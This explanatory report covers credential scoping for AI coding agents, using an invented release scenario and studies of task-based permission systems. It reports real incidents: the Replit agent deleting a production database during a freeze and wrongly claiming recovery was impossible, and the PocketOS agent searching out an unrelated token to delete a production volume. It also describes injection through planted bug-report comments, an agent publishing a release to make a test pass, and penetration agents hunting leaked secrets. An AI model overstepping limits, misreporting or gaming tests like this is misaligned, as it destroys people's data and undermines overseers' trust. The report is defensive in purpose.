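# Credential scoping for AI agents: limiting what a model can do with real certificates, keys and publishing rights

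## What credentials an agent holds and why its judgement cannot be the limit

Credential scoping, a long-standing practice in computer security, restricts what a program can do with the passwords, keys and tokens it holds. In this report, an agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, running commands and sending requests. Companies often let agents use the same live credentials as their developers, such as tokens that can rewrite a code repository, rights to publish packages that strangers install, and keys whose signatures other computers trust. An agent that misreads an instruction while holding such a credential can publish a release or erase a database by mistake.

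### How a request reaches a service

A language model only produces output; some other program has to act on it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. The model receives a list of tool definitions and emits a structured call, a host program executes the call, and the result goes back to the model, where it may shape the next call. The host, which is ordinary software, attaches a credential and sends the request. The arrangement is looser with a command line, where the model writes a command, the host runs it, and the command picks up whatever credentials it finds in that machine's files and settings.

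A service receives the request and the credential. Under *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), which specifies one very common sort of token, the service only has to validate the token and, if it is valid, serve the request. It doesn't check the reason for the request, and it doesn't receive what a person asked for or how the model interpreted it.

Most credentials that agents hold are of four kinds. An API key is a fixed string that a service issues to an account and accepts with each request, usually until someone revokes it. A bearer token works for whoever presents it, without proof that they hold a cryptographic key. Many API keys are bearer tokens, but OAuth tokens can also be short-lived, and the sample token in Jones and Hardt expires after 3,600 seconds. The holder of a private key uses it to compute a signature and never sends the key itself. A certificate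 is a signed statement that ties the matching public key to a named person, company or machine for a stated period, so others can establish whose signature it is. Workload identity removes the need for a stored secret. The platform that runs a program issues it proof of its identity, and the program exchanges that proof for credentials that soon expire.

These differences matter a great deal against theft, but much less against mistakes by the legitimate holder. Someone who intercepts a bearer token can use it, but intercepting a signature does not let them sign anything else. If an agent can run the signing command and signs the wrong file, the signature is still valid.

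An opinion piece in SC Media argues that AI tools have brought back habits that security teams spent a decade removing. The maximum lifetime of website certificates fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 47 days in 2029, yet companies frequently connect agents to their systems with static API keys and long-lived tokens in configuration files. The piece gives no figure for how many companies do this.

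A valid credential establishes who is calling, which is separate from what the caller may do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) distinguishes authenticating, which is verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, from authorizing, which is granting access. OAuth has a separate error for each kind of failure. A service should answer an expired or revoked token with code 401, "invalid token", and a valid token that doesn't cover the request with 403, "insufficient scope". Scope is the set of actions and resources for which a service accepts a credential. Each authorization server defines its own scope values, so a company can restrict a token only as narrowly as the service's designers allowed.

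Limiting what an agent can do depends almost entirely on authorization, because authentication almost always succeeds. An agent that runs on a developer's account authenticates as that developer.

### An invented release

This example uses an invented company with ordinary kinds of credentials. The company maintains a desktop application and a software library. It publishes the library on npm and PyPI, the public registries from which JavaScript and Python developers install packages. Its agent runs on a developer's account because this required no setup, and the agent can use seven credentials through that account.

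| Credential | Kind | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub token | Bearer token | Reading and changing all 40 of the company's code repositories |
| npm token | Bearer token | Publishing the JavaScript package |
| PyPI token | Bearer token | Publishing the Python package |
| Code-signing key | Private key with certificate | Signing any file in the company's name |
| Apple notarization credential | API key | Submitting Mac applications for Apple's malware scan |
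| Cloud administrator key | API key | Creating, changing or deleting anything in the cloud account |
| Production database password | Password | Reading, changing or deleting customer data |

A manager tells an agent to "get the 3.0 release ready". She wants a new version number, a list of changes, a test run and a build her colleagues can look at on Monday, but the agent takes this as an order to release 3.0.

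The agent merges the development branch and marks the result in GitHub as version 3.0.0. It publishes the library to npm and then to PyPI, and other companies' projects that automatically accept new versions begin to install it. Next the agent builds the desktop application, signs it with the company's key and submits it to Apple, whose malware scan finds nothing. It uses the cloud key to upload the application to the server where customers' copies get their updates. Version 3.0 expects a different database layout, so the agent runs the conversion script on the production database. The script deletes a table that version 2 still reads, so customers who have not updated can no longer log in. Customers who have updated are running software that nobody finished testing.

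No credential leaked and no outsider took part. Each service's check worked correctly, because the credential was valid and the request was within its scope. The company can restore the table from last night's backup, if there is one, but it cannot remove the packages from other people's machines, and every copy of the application carries the company's genuine signature.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

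The classical answer to this situation is least privilege, the rule that a program should hold only the rights its current job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for it is that it limits the damage from accidents and errors, which can happen without an attacker. They add that when someone misuses a right, there are fewer privileged programs to examine. They illustrate shared protection with a vault of diamonds, where anyone who has the combination can take any of the stones. Likewise, anyone who has the invented company's GitHub token can get into any of the 40 repositories it covers.

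Two of their other principles cover how to apply the rule. Complete mediation requires a check of authority on every access to every object. Fail-safe defaults means that a system starts from no access and lists what it permits, rather than allowing everything except what it lists as forbidden. They prefer a list of permissions because its omissions are easier to notice. When a permission is missing, the system refuses a legitimate request and the person affected soon complains, whereas a missing prohibition lets the system allow something it should have refused, which nobody may notice in normal use.

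Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to the programs of 1975, because "the job" keeps changing. A backup program does the same thing every night, whereas an agent may correct a spelling mistake in the morning and prepare a release in the afternoon, with the model picking its tools as it goes. It is easiest to give the agent the rights for every task it might ever receive and leave them in place. The agent in the example has this kind of standing access, which is valid whether or not a current task needs it.

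The other classical idea concerns a program that misuses authority it legitimately holds. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988, *Operating Systems Review*), the standard account, tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler, which translates source code into a form a machine can run, was installed in a directory called SYSX. Tymshare's staff gave it a licence to write files in that directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. Because of the licence, the operating system let the compiler open that file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

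Hardy then considers changing the compiler itself. It could refuse to write to other directories, but users had good reasons to want output there. It could refuse to write debugging output into SYSX, but some users might have proper access to that directory. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one was added. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong when someone added the licence.

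Hardy argues that the compiler held authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a particular write. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that identify a file and authorize its use. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file to pass.

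An agent is in the same position as Hardy's compiler, but with far more inputs. It takes text from the person who set the task and also from bug reports, web pages and the results of its own tools, and it acts on all of this with the developer's credentials. An agent that follows suggestions in bug reports does little harm until someone puts a publishing token on the same machine. Surapani and colleagues treat planted instructions as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content uses the authority of the human user. Fixing the agent itself also looks less promising than fixing the compiler did for Hardy. An engineer could have listed every place where the compiler wrote a file, but no one can list a model's calls in advance, because each one can depend on anything the model has read.

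### Three causes of the same request

Suppose the invented agent publishes version 3.0 to npm when nobody wanted it to. It may have misunderstood, as it did above. Or an outsider may have misled it by commenting on a bug report that the tests will pass only once the current branch is on both registries. The agent read the comment as part of its work and complied. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The remaining possibility is that the agent knowingly exceeded its task. In that case, it had worked out that the manager wanted only preparation, but one test installs version 3.0 from the public registry, and publishing was the quickest way to make that test pass.

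npm receives the same request with the same token in each case. If the agent's credential does not cover publishing, the registry refuses each time, and the company need not have predicted which failure to expect. That is the case for placing the limit at the receiving service. Its reach is exactly as wide as what it withholds, however. An agent that has to change the library's code can also damage the library's code, for any of these reasons, and a scope that permits the one permits the other.

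A sentence in the prompt, such as "never publish without approval", works differently because the model has to interpret it, and the model's interpretation is what is in doubt. An agent that has misunderstood can take the manager's request as the approval, and an outsider can write in the bug report that a maintainer has already approved. An agent that knowingly goes beyond its task can disregard the sentence too. Such instructions are worth including because they are easy to write and probably make harmful calls rarer, but they do not limit the damage when they fail. Saltzer and Schroeder made a similar distinction in 1975. They noted that many commercial systems had features that helped prevent mistakes but could not stop a determined user, and they declined to count those features as security.

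### The Replit deletion of July 2025

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses, was building an application on Replit, where users create software by instructing an agent in plain language. He had declared a freeze, during which the agent was not to change anything without his permission. Fortune reported that the agent deleted the live database during the freeze. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

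The code freeze consisted only of instructions to the agent. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters among Lemkin's instructions. These may not all have concerned the freeze, because The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes the same remark beside another complaint, that the agent had made up a database of 4,000 fictional people. The agent had direct access to the production data because development and production shared a single database, which Lemkin had not realised. He concluded that nobody could enforce a code freeze in an application like Replit, and wrote that the agent broke the freeze again seconds after he posted this.

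When asked for an explanation, the agent said it had panicked at empty query results and run commands without authorization, but a model's account of itself is weak evidence of what went wrong. The agent also told Lemkin, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that included database changes. The rollback worked when Lemkin tried it. It is still unclear whether the agent misunderstood the freeze or disregarded it. If the database had refused deletions from the agent's credential, the records would have survived either way.

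Replit moved to a limit of that kind. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible" and announced an automatic separation of development and production databases. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent now works on the development database and can read production data through a read-only copy, but cannot modify the production database. It can still affect production indirectly, because when a user publishes the application, Replit applies the agent's changes to the structure of the development database, including deleted tables, to production. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user to approve them. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported Lemkin's advice to be completely sure what data an agent can touch before using it.

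## Listing what the agent can reach and which actions cannot be undone

Lemkin's advice is hard to follow from memory, because developers collect credentials over years and forget many of them. A company needs an inventory of every credential the agent's commands could use and the worst thing each one allows. The search has to run on the agent's machine and under the agent's account, since these determine what its commands can read. An ordinary script should do the search and record each secret's location and last few characters. If the agent searches instead, the secrets end up in the text the model reads.

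### Where to look

1. Environment variables are named values that a program passes on to the programs it starts. An agent started from a developer's terminal receives the terminal's variables, and so do the agent's commands. One of these may be a publishing token that the developer set months ago for a single release.

2. Configuration and credential files come next. Package managers and cloud tools keep credentials in hidden files in the user's home directory, and many projects have their own file of passwords. The agent's own settings need checking too. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports research by Apiiro, a security company, on the coding agent Claude Code. When a developer approves a command with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the whole command in a settings file, including any password in it. Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public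 copies of this file on GitHub. Scanners often miss them because they look for the typical format of a key, and a password typed into a command can be an ordinary word.

3. System keychains are the operating system's encrypted stores for passwords, and they are usually open while the developer is logged in. Git, the program that records versions of code, can fetch a token from the keychain each time it sends changes to a server. An agent can therefore use a credential that it never reads and that a search of files will not find.

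4. Git history keeps a snapshot of the project for every recorded change, or commit. Deleting a password from today's files leaves it in the older snapshots, so the search has to cover every branch and every past version. Agents also add to the problem. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, reports that about 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code's help leaked one, twice the usual rate on GitHub.

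5. Build systems hold secrets and hand them to the jobs that test and package the software. The developer's machine may have no copy, but an agent that can edit a job's instructions can make the job use them. The inventory should therefore list the secrets of every job the agent can change or start. Build output can contain secrets as well. Palo Alto Networks found a Microsoft project that had uploaded its whole working directory as build output, with a valid GitHub token still inside.

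6. Cloud metadata services give a rented machine the temporary credentials of whatever role the company assigned to it. Programs on the machine can usually get them by sending a request to a fixed local network address. They need not be in any file, so the way to find them is to send that request from the agent's own command line.

7. Command-line tools often stay logged in after the developer has finished with them. Most have a command that shows whose account is in use. Railway, a cloud hosting company, has a set-up page for coding agents with a sample session in which the agent reports that the tools are ready, "signed in as you".

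8. The right to request new tokens comes last because it can extend everything found so far. A cloud administrator key can usually create another user with a key of its own, and cancelling the first key leaves the new one working. The scope of such a credential includes whatever it could create.

Developers' laptops are only part of the search. In one analysis of compromised machines, GitGuardian classed 59% as machines that run build jobs.

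### GitGuardian's discovery test

GitGuardian also tested how well an agent finds secrets without an inventory, and described the result in Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke*. The test used a version of ARTEX, an open-source framework in which language models try to break into systems, that had no secret scanner. The researchers planted nine credentials across configuration files, old commits and side branches in a simulated GitHub repository. Some prompts told the agent to look for exposed secrets, while others only asked it to assess the repository's security.

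Whenever the agent investigated the repository, it found eight of the nine credentials. It began looking for them after 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt did not mention credentials, and it used only git and a standard text-search command. It also recovered an Amazon cloud key that had been in the files for only one commit.

The vendor that ran this test sells products that address the problem. The article doesn't give the number of runs, the name of the model, or how often the agent did not investigate at all. An agent built for break-ins is also more likely to look for secrets than one preparing a release. The result is still good evidence that deleting a secret from the current files doesn't hide it from an agent with a command line.

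The model declined to use the credentials, so the test went no further than finding them. In a real intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in November 2026, an ARTEX agent found a leaked secret on public GitHub and signed in with it. It was copying data from a store of cloud keys and passwords five minutes after starting its search.

### What to record about each credential

Each entry needs an owner, a real scope, a lifetime and a means of revocation. The owner is the person who knows which programs depend on the credential and can decide to cancel it. The lifetime is the expiry date, if there is one. According to the Help Net Security article, more than 64% of the secrets that GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. The means of revocation is the exact page or command that cancels the credential, and the names of the people who may use it. Removing the secret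 from a file does not revoke it, because the service still accepts any copy.

Determining a token's real scope takes the most work. Its creator can give it any name, and the service ignores that name when deciding whether to accept a request. The recorded purpose shows what somebody intended to do with the token, not what it allows. Documentation helps, but it can be out of date.

The reliable way to learn a credential's scope is to try it. The tester first uses it to list everything it gives access to. If a token meant for one project gives access to twelve, its scope is wider than its owner thought. The tester then creates something disposable, such as an empty repository or storage volume, and tries to change and delete it with the same credential. The tester records the result and the date in the inventory, because the service may change its rules.

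Publishing tokens are harder to test, since a successful test is a public release. PyPI runs a separate test registry, but it uses its own accounts and tokens, so a test there doesn't show what the live token can do. The company has to rely on the scope shown in the registry's settings.

### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, and it kept its production database on Railway. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the database's deletion to Friday, April 24, 2026. PocketOS's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

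The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, the environment where PocketOS tries out changes, when it ran into credentials that did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, the storage in which a database keeps its files. It needed a token to do so, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task.

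Crane had created that token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services. The agent sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service, containing the token and the identifier of the volume to delete, which held the production database. Crane writes that the deletion took nine seconds and that Railway asked for no confirmation.

Railway accepted the request because the token covered the whole account, including every workspace. Crane had not known this, and he writes that he would never have stored the token if he had. An inventory would probably have caught the problem, since a search of the files would have turned up the token, and a trial deletion of an empty volume would have shown that it could do far more than manage web addresses.

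PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules. When asked afterwards why it had deleted the volume, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also quoted a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user requested them. As with the Replit agent, the agent's own explanation is weak evidence of what went wrong. The rule as worded may not have covered the deletion, which was a request to a hosting company's API rather than a git command.

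Deleting the volume also deleted its backups. The latest copy Crane could restore was three months old, so when customers arrived for their cars on Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of who they were. He spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

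PocketOS did get its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes an April 27 post in which Crane relayed the news from Railway's chief executive, and describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Abdelwahab also writes that the customer has all its data back. Accounts based on the first days differ. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) still lists "significant data loss".

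Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the backups. Crane believed they were gone, because Railway stored them in the volume and warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes them. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard. He also says Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster, whether or not a customer sets up backups. Judging by his post, Crane seems not to have known about these copies.

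Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane writes that nobody could limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens for a single workspace, project or environment within a project, though he concedes that the page for creating them did not make the choice obvious. A token for staging alone would presumably have prevented the deletion. But these narrower tokens only limit where an agent can act, and Crane also wanted to limit what it could do there. Managing the web addresses of live services would probably have required a production token, and Abdelwahab describes nothing that would have stopped such a token from deleting the production volume.

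Railway's API now allows 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, as its dashboard already did, and Railway also delays deleting the backups. Previously, the API deleted volumes immediately. In a thread on Railway's help forum, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee explained this difference to a customer whose volume had been deleted on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. Abdelwahab promises to look again at how customers choose a token's scope, but he does not announce an end to account-wide tokens.

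### How far each action can be undone

Crane got his data back because Railway had copies he did not control. For each action a credential allows, the inventory should record what the company could reverse by itself, how long it would have to do so, and what effects would remain afterward.

Two rows of the table below need explanation. A transparency log is a public list whose entries can't be changed or removed once added. Certificate issuers and some signing services record the certificates and signatures they produce in these logs so that anyone can spot one that should not exist. A trusted timestamp is an independent record of when someone signed a file. It lets a signature stay valid after its certificate expires, but it also complicates withdrawing a bad signature.

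The table lists actions roughly from easiest to hardest to undo. The providers' rules it gives are long-standing, except for Railway's, which dates from April 2026. Providers change these rules, so each entry in an inventory needs the date it was last checked.

| Action | What the owner can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Force-pushing a branch (replacing its history on the server) | Push the old history back from any complete copy | Copies of the replacement that others have already fetched |
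| Scheduling the deletion of a key in Amazon's key service | Cancel during a waiting period of 7 to 30 days | After that, data encrypted only with that key stays unreadable |
| Deleting a Railway volume | Undo within 48 hours | After that, only backups stored elsewhere |
| Publishing a release on PyPI | Delete it, or mark it so that installers normally skip it | Installed copies; PyPI never accepts the same file name again |
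| Publishing a version on npm | Unpublish within 72 hours if no other public package depends on it; later, only if it also has few downloads and a single owner | Installed copies; nobody can use the version number again |
| Obtaining a certificate | Ask the issuer to revoke it | Software that does not check for revocation accepts it until it expires |
| Distributing signed software | Have the certificate revoked and publish a replacement | Installed copies; signatures with an earlier trusted timestamp often stay valid |
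| Adding an entry to a transparency log | Nothing | The entry itself, permanently |

Reversing an action does not undo the harm it caused before it was reversed. In March 2026, attackers compromised Trivy, a widely used security scanner. Darktrace reports that they force-pushed 75 of the 76 version tags of the component that runs Trivy in build jobs, changing them to point to malicious code. Trivy's developers could move the tags back, but the attackers had already collected passwords and cloud credentials on a large scale.

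Similar deletions can also differ in how far they can be undone. In another thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer had run a command that deletes a section of a database and everything in it, and asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received. The reply called these "two very different scenarios", because PocketOS's agent had deleted the volume, a case for which Railway keeps a snapshot. The conversion script in the invented release also deletes its table from inside the database, so a 48-hour delay on deleting volumes would not help.

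A recent backup would help, as would point-in-time recovery, which returns a database to a chosen moment. According to Railway's documentation, point-in-time recovery works only for the period in which the service has archived the database's changes, so archiving has to be switched on before the accident. Restoring an ordinary volume backup on Railway also removes any newer backups, so restoring the wrong one first can make matters worse.

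### Ranking the seven credentials

The invented company can now rank its agent's credentials by the worst action each allows, comparing those actions first by how much of the damage would be permanent and then by how many people outside the company it would affect.

| Rank | Credential | Worst action | What the company cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cloud administrator key | Deleting the production database and every backup in the same account | Loss of any data without a copy elsewhere |
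| 2 | npm token | Publishing a harmful version that other projects install automatically | Whatever that code has done on other people's machines |
| 3 | PyPI token | The same, for Python projects | The same |
| 4 | Code-signing key | Signing a harmful program in the company's name | The genuine signature on every copy |
| 5 | Production database password | Copying customer records to a public place | The disclosure |
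| 6 | GitHub token | Copying private source code to a public repository | Copies that others have made |
| 7 | Apple notarization credential | Getting a harmful Mac application through Apple's scan | Very little, unless someone has also signed and distributed the application |

The cloud key comes first partly because an agent with it could also replace the application on the update server, or create new keys that keep working after the company cancels the old one. npm ranks above PyPI because the company can delete a bad release from PyPI, but if another public package depends on the library, it cannot unpublish the version from npm on its own, even in the first hour.

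The middle of the ranking is debatable. The signing key ranks below the publishing tokens because a signed file does no harm until it reaches someone, while a published package can start spreading at once. A company with medical records in its database would have good reason to put the database password second.

The GitHub token is the hardest to rank because its real scope depends on the build system. Anyone who can change a repository can often change its build jobs, which may have access to other secrets. If one of the 40 repositories has a job that uses the cloud administrator key, the GitHub token belongs beside that key at the top of the table.

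## Deciding which rights a task needs

The manager only wanted the agent to prepare the 3.0 release. That requires one of the agent's seven credentials, the GitHub token, and access to only one of the 40 repositories the token covers. An inventory shows what the agent could do with the other credentials and repositories, but a person or program still has to decide which rights each job needs.

### Four levels of narrowing

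The coarsest limit is on which tools the model can see. If the host program leaves out the publishing tool, the model cannot call it. This is easy to set up, but it does little to restrict an agent with a command line, which can publish by running the npm command. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several agent frameworks and found that they limit which tools are available but do not, by default, check that each call is authorized.

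A stricter method uses a program outside the model to inspect each call before it runs and refuse any that the task's rules do not allow. It could permit a commit but refuse a publication. Command lines are hard to check here too, because the agent can put the publishing command in a script and run that.

Arguments are the details of a call, such as the repository, the branch or the recipient. A rule that allows the agent to push changes would cover all 40 repositories, while a rule on arguments could restrict it to one branch of the library. OAuth scopes seldom restrict arguments. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that can ask its customer to allow transfers, but with a scope that doesn't specify the amount or the recipient.

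The last level is the data that comes back. An agent that checks whether 3.0 will work with customers' settings may need to know how many customers use each setting, but not their names. Returning less data also gives the model less text where an outsider could have planted instructions.

All four levels also apply when an agent hands part of its work to another agent. Surapani and colleagues write that in a well-formed system, authority only shrinks as it passes from one agent to the next.

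### Roles, written policies and derived rights

The simplest way to choose rights is by role. A company could define a "release maintainer" role and give its agent the same rights as a person in that job. Roles are predictable and rarely block the agent's work, but an agent asked only to prepare a release would also be able to publish it, since maintainers do both.

A hand-written policy for each workflow can separate preparing a release from publishing one. Someone lists the rights for each, a colleague reviews both lists, and the manager picks one when she starts the job, so no model has to interpret her words to choose the rights. However, someone must write a policy for every workflow and keep it current, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that writing such rules by hand is error-prone. This approach also doesn't cover unusual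 tasks that fit no workflow.

In the newest approach, a program reads each task description and predicts which rights the agent will need, which covers tasks that nobody foresaw. The program can mistakenly grant a right the task does not need (an over-grant) or withhold one it does (an under-grant).

### Noyan's evaluation

Noyan (2026) measured how much derived rights add to a role in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*. The test used 600 synthetic task descriptions from Noyan's earlier paper, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*. The tasks are set in an imaginary company with six departments, and each is labelled with the fewest permissions it needs out of 15, which include reading a database and sending email outside the company. In a human review of 60 tasks, agreement on the labels was 0.967, where 1 is perfect and 0 is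 the level expected by chance, but this was calculated after disagreements had been settled.

Each of the 15 permissions has a weight based on its risk. Four have a weight of 3, eight have 2 and three have 1, so an agent that holds them all has an exposure of 31. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. The model outputs a confidence for each permission, and the system grants the permission if that confidence passes a cutoff. The recommended cutoffs are 0.8 for the riskiest permissions, 0.6 for the middle group and 0.4 for the rest.

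| Arrangement | Weighted exposure removed | Test tasks lacking a needed right |
|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling alone | 27.9% | 2% |
| Task classifier alone | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both together | 84.4% | 23% |

The classifier accounts for nearly all of the reduction. It left about 4.9 of the 31 points on an average task, and only 0.53 of those were for permissions the task did not need. Adding the role ceiling increased the reduction by another 0.2 percentage points, but this is not an improvement, because it came from two tasks where the ceiling removed a right the task needed. The metric counts every removal as a gain.

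The same calculation works on the invented company's seven credentials. The four ranked highest in the inventory get a weight of 3 each, the next two get 2 each and the last gets 1, for a total of 17.

| Credential | Weight | Release maintainer role | Preparing 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud administrator key | 3 | Removed | Removed |
| npm token | 3 | Kept | Removed |
| PyPI token | 3 | Kept | Removed |
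| Code-signing key | 3 | Kept | Removed |
| Production database password | 2 | Removed | Removed |
| GitHub token | 2 | Kept | Kept |
| Apple notarization credential | 1 | Kept | Removed |
| **Weight removed** | **of 17** | **5 (29.4%)** | **15 (88.2%)** |

Taking away the GitHub token as well would raise the score to 100% but leave the agent unable to do anything, so Noyan says to read the score together with the rate of under-grants.

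The average score also changes little when a serious mistake is rare. Suppose the classifier misreads the manager's request as an order to release and grants everything the role ceiling allows. The removal score for that task drops from 88.2% to 29.4%. If this happens once in 100 otherwise identical tasks, the average falls only to 87.6%, even though the company may have published a version it cannot withdraw.

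Before the experiments, Noyan decided that the system should block real work only if fewer than 10% of tasks lacked a permission they needed and precision was at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, averaged over the 15 permissions. No setting met both conditions. The recommended setting had a precision of 0.915 but left 21% of tasks without a permission they needed. A flat cutoff of 0.8 raised precision to 0.941 but increased that share to 27%. Noyan also tried Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger commercial model, with six worked examples in its prompt. At its main setting, only 11% of tasks lacked a needed permission, but 42% received at least one they didn't need, compared with 23% for RoBERTa-large at the same cutoffs.

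Replacing the classifier's decision on external email with a fixed list of allowed cases reduced under-grants to 18%. The remaining under-grants were spread almost evenly over twelve permissions, so no other single fix would have helped much. With only 100 test tasks, the true rate behind the measured 21% could be anywhere from about 14% to 30%, and even 14% misses the standard.

Noyan's design has a third layer, which forbids risky combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and sending web requests. This layer had no effect when the classifier was on. With the classifier off, it removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the weighted exposure in three departments and blocked 6% to 31% of their legitimate tasks. Nearly all of these tasks needed only one of the two permissions but were blocked because the department's role included both. Noyan concludes that such rules should apply when an agent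 tries to use the second permission, but the study did not test this.

All 600 descriptions are legitimate requests, and the test tasks come from the same departments as the training tasks. The results therefore provide little evidence of how the classifier would perform at a company outside its training data, or on descriptions that an attacker has altered.

### Five systems for task-level rights

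Other systems go beyond choosing permissions from a list, and they differ mainly in what information they use. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes rules based on the user's request and the list of tools, for example that the agent may send a Slack message only to Alice. Ordinary software then checks every tool call against the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows.

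The model may propose new rules as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions by proof, then checks whether the new rules would permit any call that the old ones did not. If they would permit nothing new, Progent applies them at once. Otherwise, the change needs approval from a person or a preset rule.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with planted instructions. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Progent approved every expansion automatically in these runs, so the approval step contributed nothing to the low rates, which are evidence that GPT-4o wrote good rules. When the first set of rules stayed fixed for the whole task, 2.5% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded. When a person reviewed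 the first rules and every expansion, none succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few to read.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, which applies a similar idea to coding agents. CapScope obtains a prediction of the rights a task needs before any repository text or tool output is available, and sets it as a ceiling for the whole task. Sub-agents can receive only rights within that ceiling. The implementation uses Pi, an open-source toolkit whose agent can read, write and edit files and run commands. CapScope intercepts each call before it runs, and tells the model why if it refuses one. In the invented release, the agent would see the planted comment, which says the tests need version 3.0 on both registries, only after the ceiling was in place.

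AgenTRIM, another system of this kind, limits the tools available to the agent at each step of its work.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) has the agent list the calls it intends to make. A solver weights each OAuth scope by the number of operations it permits, then looks for the set with the lowest total weight that covers every call. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always produce that set, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations are available through more than one route. The user approves any scope the agent does not already have, and MiniScope holds the real credentials and checks each call.

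Language models were worse at this choice. Zhu and colleagues gave five of them the same plans. On tasks that spanned several applications, GPT-5's choices permitted 1.12 times as many operations as MiniScope's, and Qwen 3's permitted 2.19 times as many. The solver also found excess rights in six connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services. ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised read-only features but requested scopes covering 50 operations, including changing and deleting mail, although 32 would have been enough.

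The number of operations a scope allows is only a rough measure of its risk. By this measure, a scope for one publishing operation would rank as safer than a scope for ten reading operations, though Zhu and colleagues say that developers can substitute their own measures. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether the best set of scopes is unique. If two sets tie, the solver's choice between them doesn't indicate which is less dangerous.

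PAuth, the system in *Beyond OAuth*, has the receiving service decide which rights a task needs. The user signs the task text, and each service uses its own language model to translate the text into a short program. Ordinary software then extracts from that program the exact call the service should expect. If the task is "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account" and Citi reports a balance of $1,200, Citi signs that figure and Chase accepts a payment of $300 to Citi. A request for $301 prompts a question to the user.

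Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 legitimate tasks and 634 calls that deviated from them, for example by changing the recipient. PAuth blocked all 634 calls. It sent 29 of the tasks back to the user as originally worded, but allowed all 100 without sending any back once the researchers had rewritten the vague ones. One original task was to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels", and the rewritten version named the channels. PAuth requires each service, or a proxy in front of it, to run its checks.

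### When the system misreads the request too

The main objection to using a program to infer rights from a request is that it can misread the request just as the agent can. A manager who writes "Get the 3.0 release ready" could mean either preparing the release or publishing it, and a second model given the same words may well make the same guess as the agent.

Derived rights do help with the other two causes of an unwanted release. An outsider's comment in a bug report cannot influence which rights the system grants if it chose them before anyone opened the report. An agent that knowingly exceeds its task may have worked out that publishing is the quickest way to pass a test, but that reasoning does not affect the rights chosen by a classifier that reads only the request.

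A misunderstanding is different because it changes which rights the task appears to need. If the request is misread as including the publication of version 3.0.0, Progent's model could write a rule that allows it, and CapScope's ceiling could include it. MiniScope would include publishing in its smallest set of scopes because the plan contains it. It would then ask the user, who might notice the mistake if they were careful.

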